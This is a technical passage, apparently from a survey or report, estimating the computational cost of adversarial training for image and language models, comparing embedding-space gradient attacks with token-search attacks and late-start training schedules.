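Attacking a later layer reduces training time. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) perturbs values inside a ResNet-50 instead of the input pixels, to make the network less sensitive to changes in visual style. Each attack step then runs only through the layers after the perturbation. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet with six attack steps took 48 hours on four graphics processors when the perturbation was near the start of the network, and as little as 15 hours when it was in a later layer. However, the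 network may remain vulnerable to pixel changes that affect earlier layers.

### Why word-level attacks cost more

A language model's tokens come from a fixed list, so an attacker can only replace one token with another, not change it by a small amount such as 2/255. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of replacing a whole token. A search over tokens therefore has to run the model on many candidate texts, keep a good one and repeat.

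By the same operation counts as before, a forward computation takes 2ND operations and a gradient step on the input takes 4ND, for N parameters and D tokens. If a token search has R rounds and tests C candidates in each, the two kinds of attack take about

```
K gradient steps on embeddings:   4K · ND
token search:                     R · (4 + 2C) · ND
```

For instance, ten gradient steps on one training example take 40ND operations, while a token search of 100 rounds with 100 candidates each takes 20,400ND, or 510 times as many. A processor can test the candidates within a round in parallel, but it must run the rounds in order, as it does PGD steps.

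Adversarial training can avoid this search by perturbing the embeddings, as FreeLB does, or the activations in a later layer. Both can change by small amounts, so the attack is again PGD with K steps. Attacking a later layer can make each step faster, as it does for image networks.

A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real token, so resistance to such perturbations may not carry over to attacks made of actual text. A model that resists a ten-step embedding attack still needs testing against text attacks. There is also no natural equivalent, for embeddings, of the 8/255 limit on perturbation size used for images.

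### How many steps language models need

Recent evidence on the number of attack steps comes mainly from attacks on trained models. In Ciosek and colleagues' embedding attacks with exact gradients, a one-step attack missed much of what a longer attack found, and most of the gain came in the first five steps. Those results don't show how much robustness each step would add in training. Adversarial training might flatten the loss and make the later steps less useful, as it does for image networks.

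Earlier work limited the added computation by attacking only late in training. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) perturbs embeddings to improve models that combine pictures and text. Like FreeLB, it averages the weight gradients from every attack step. The smaller model trained normally for 100,000 updates and then adversarially for another 100,000. To save time, the larger model trained adversarially for only 75,000 of its 500,000 updates.

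If each adversarial update takes K passes, as in FreeLB, the total relative to ordinary training is

```
smaller model:   0.50 + 0.50 K
larger model:    0.85 + 0.15 K
```

With three steps, the smaller model would take 2.0 times the computation of ordinary training and the larger one 1.3 times. With ten steps, they would take 5.5 and 2.35 times. A late start therefore greatly reduces the computation that a longer attack adds. However, this work was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how many steps a language model needs to resist an attacker.
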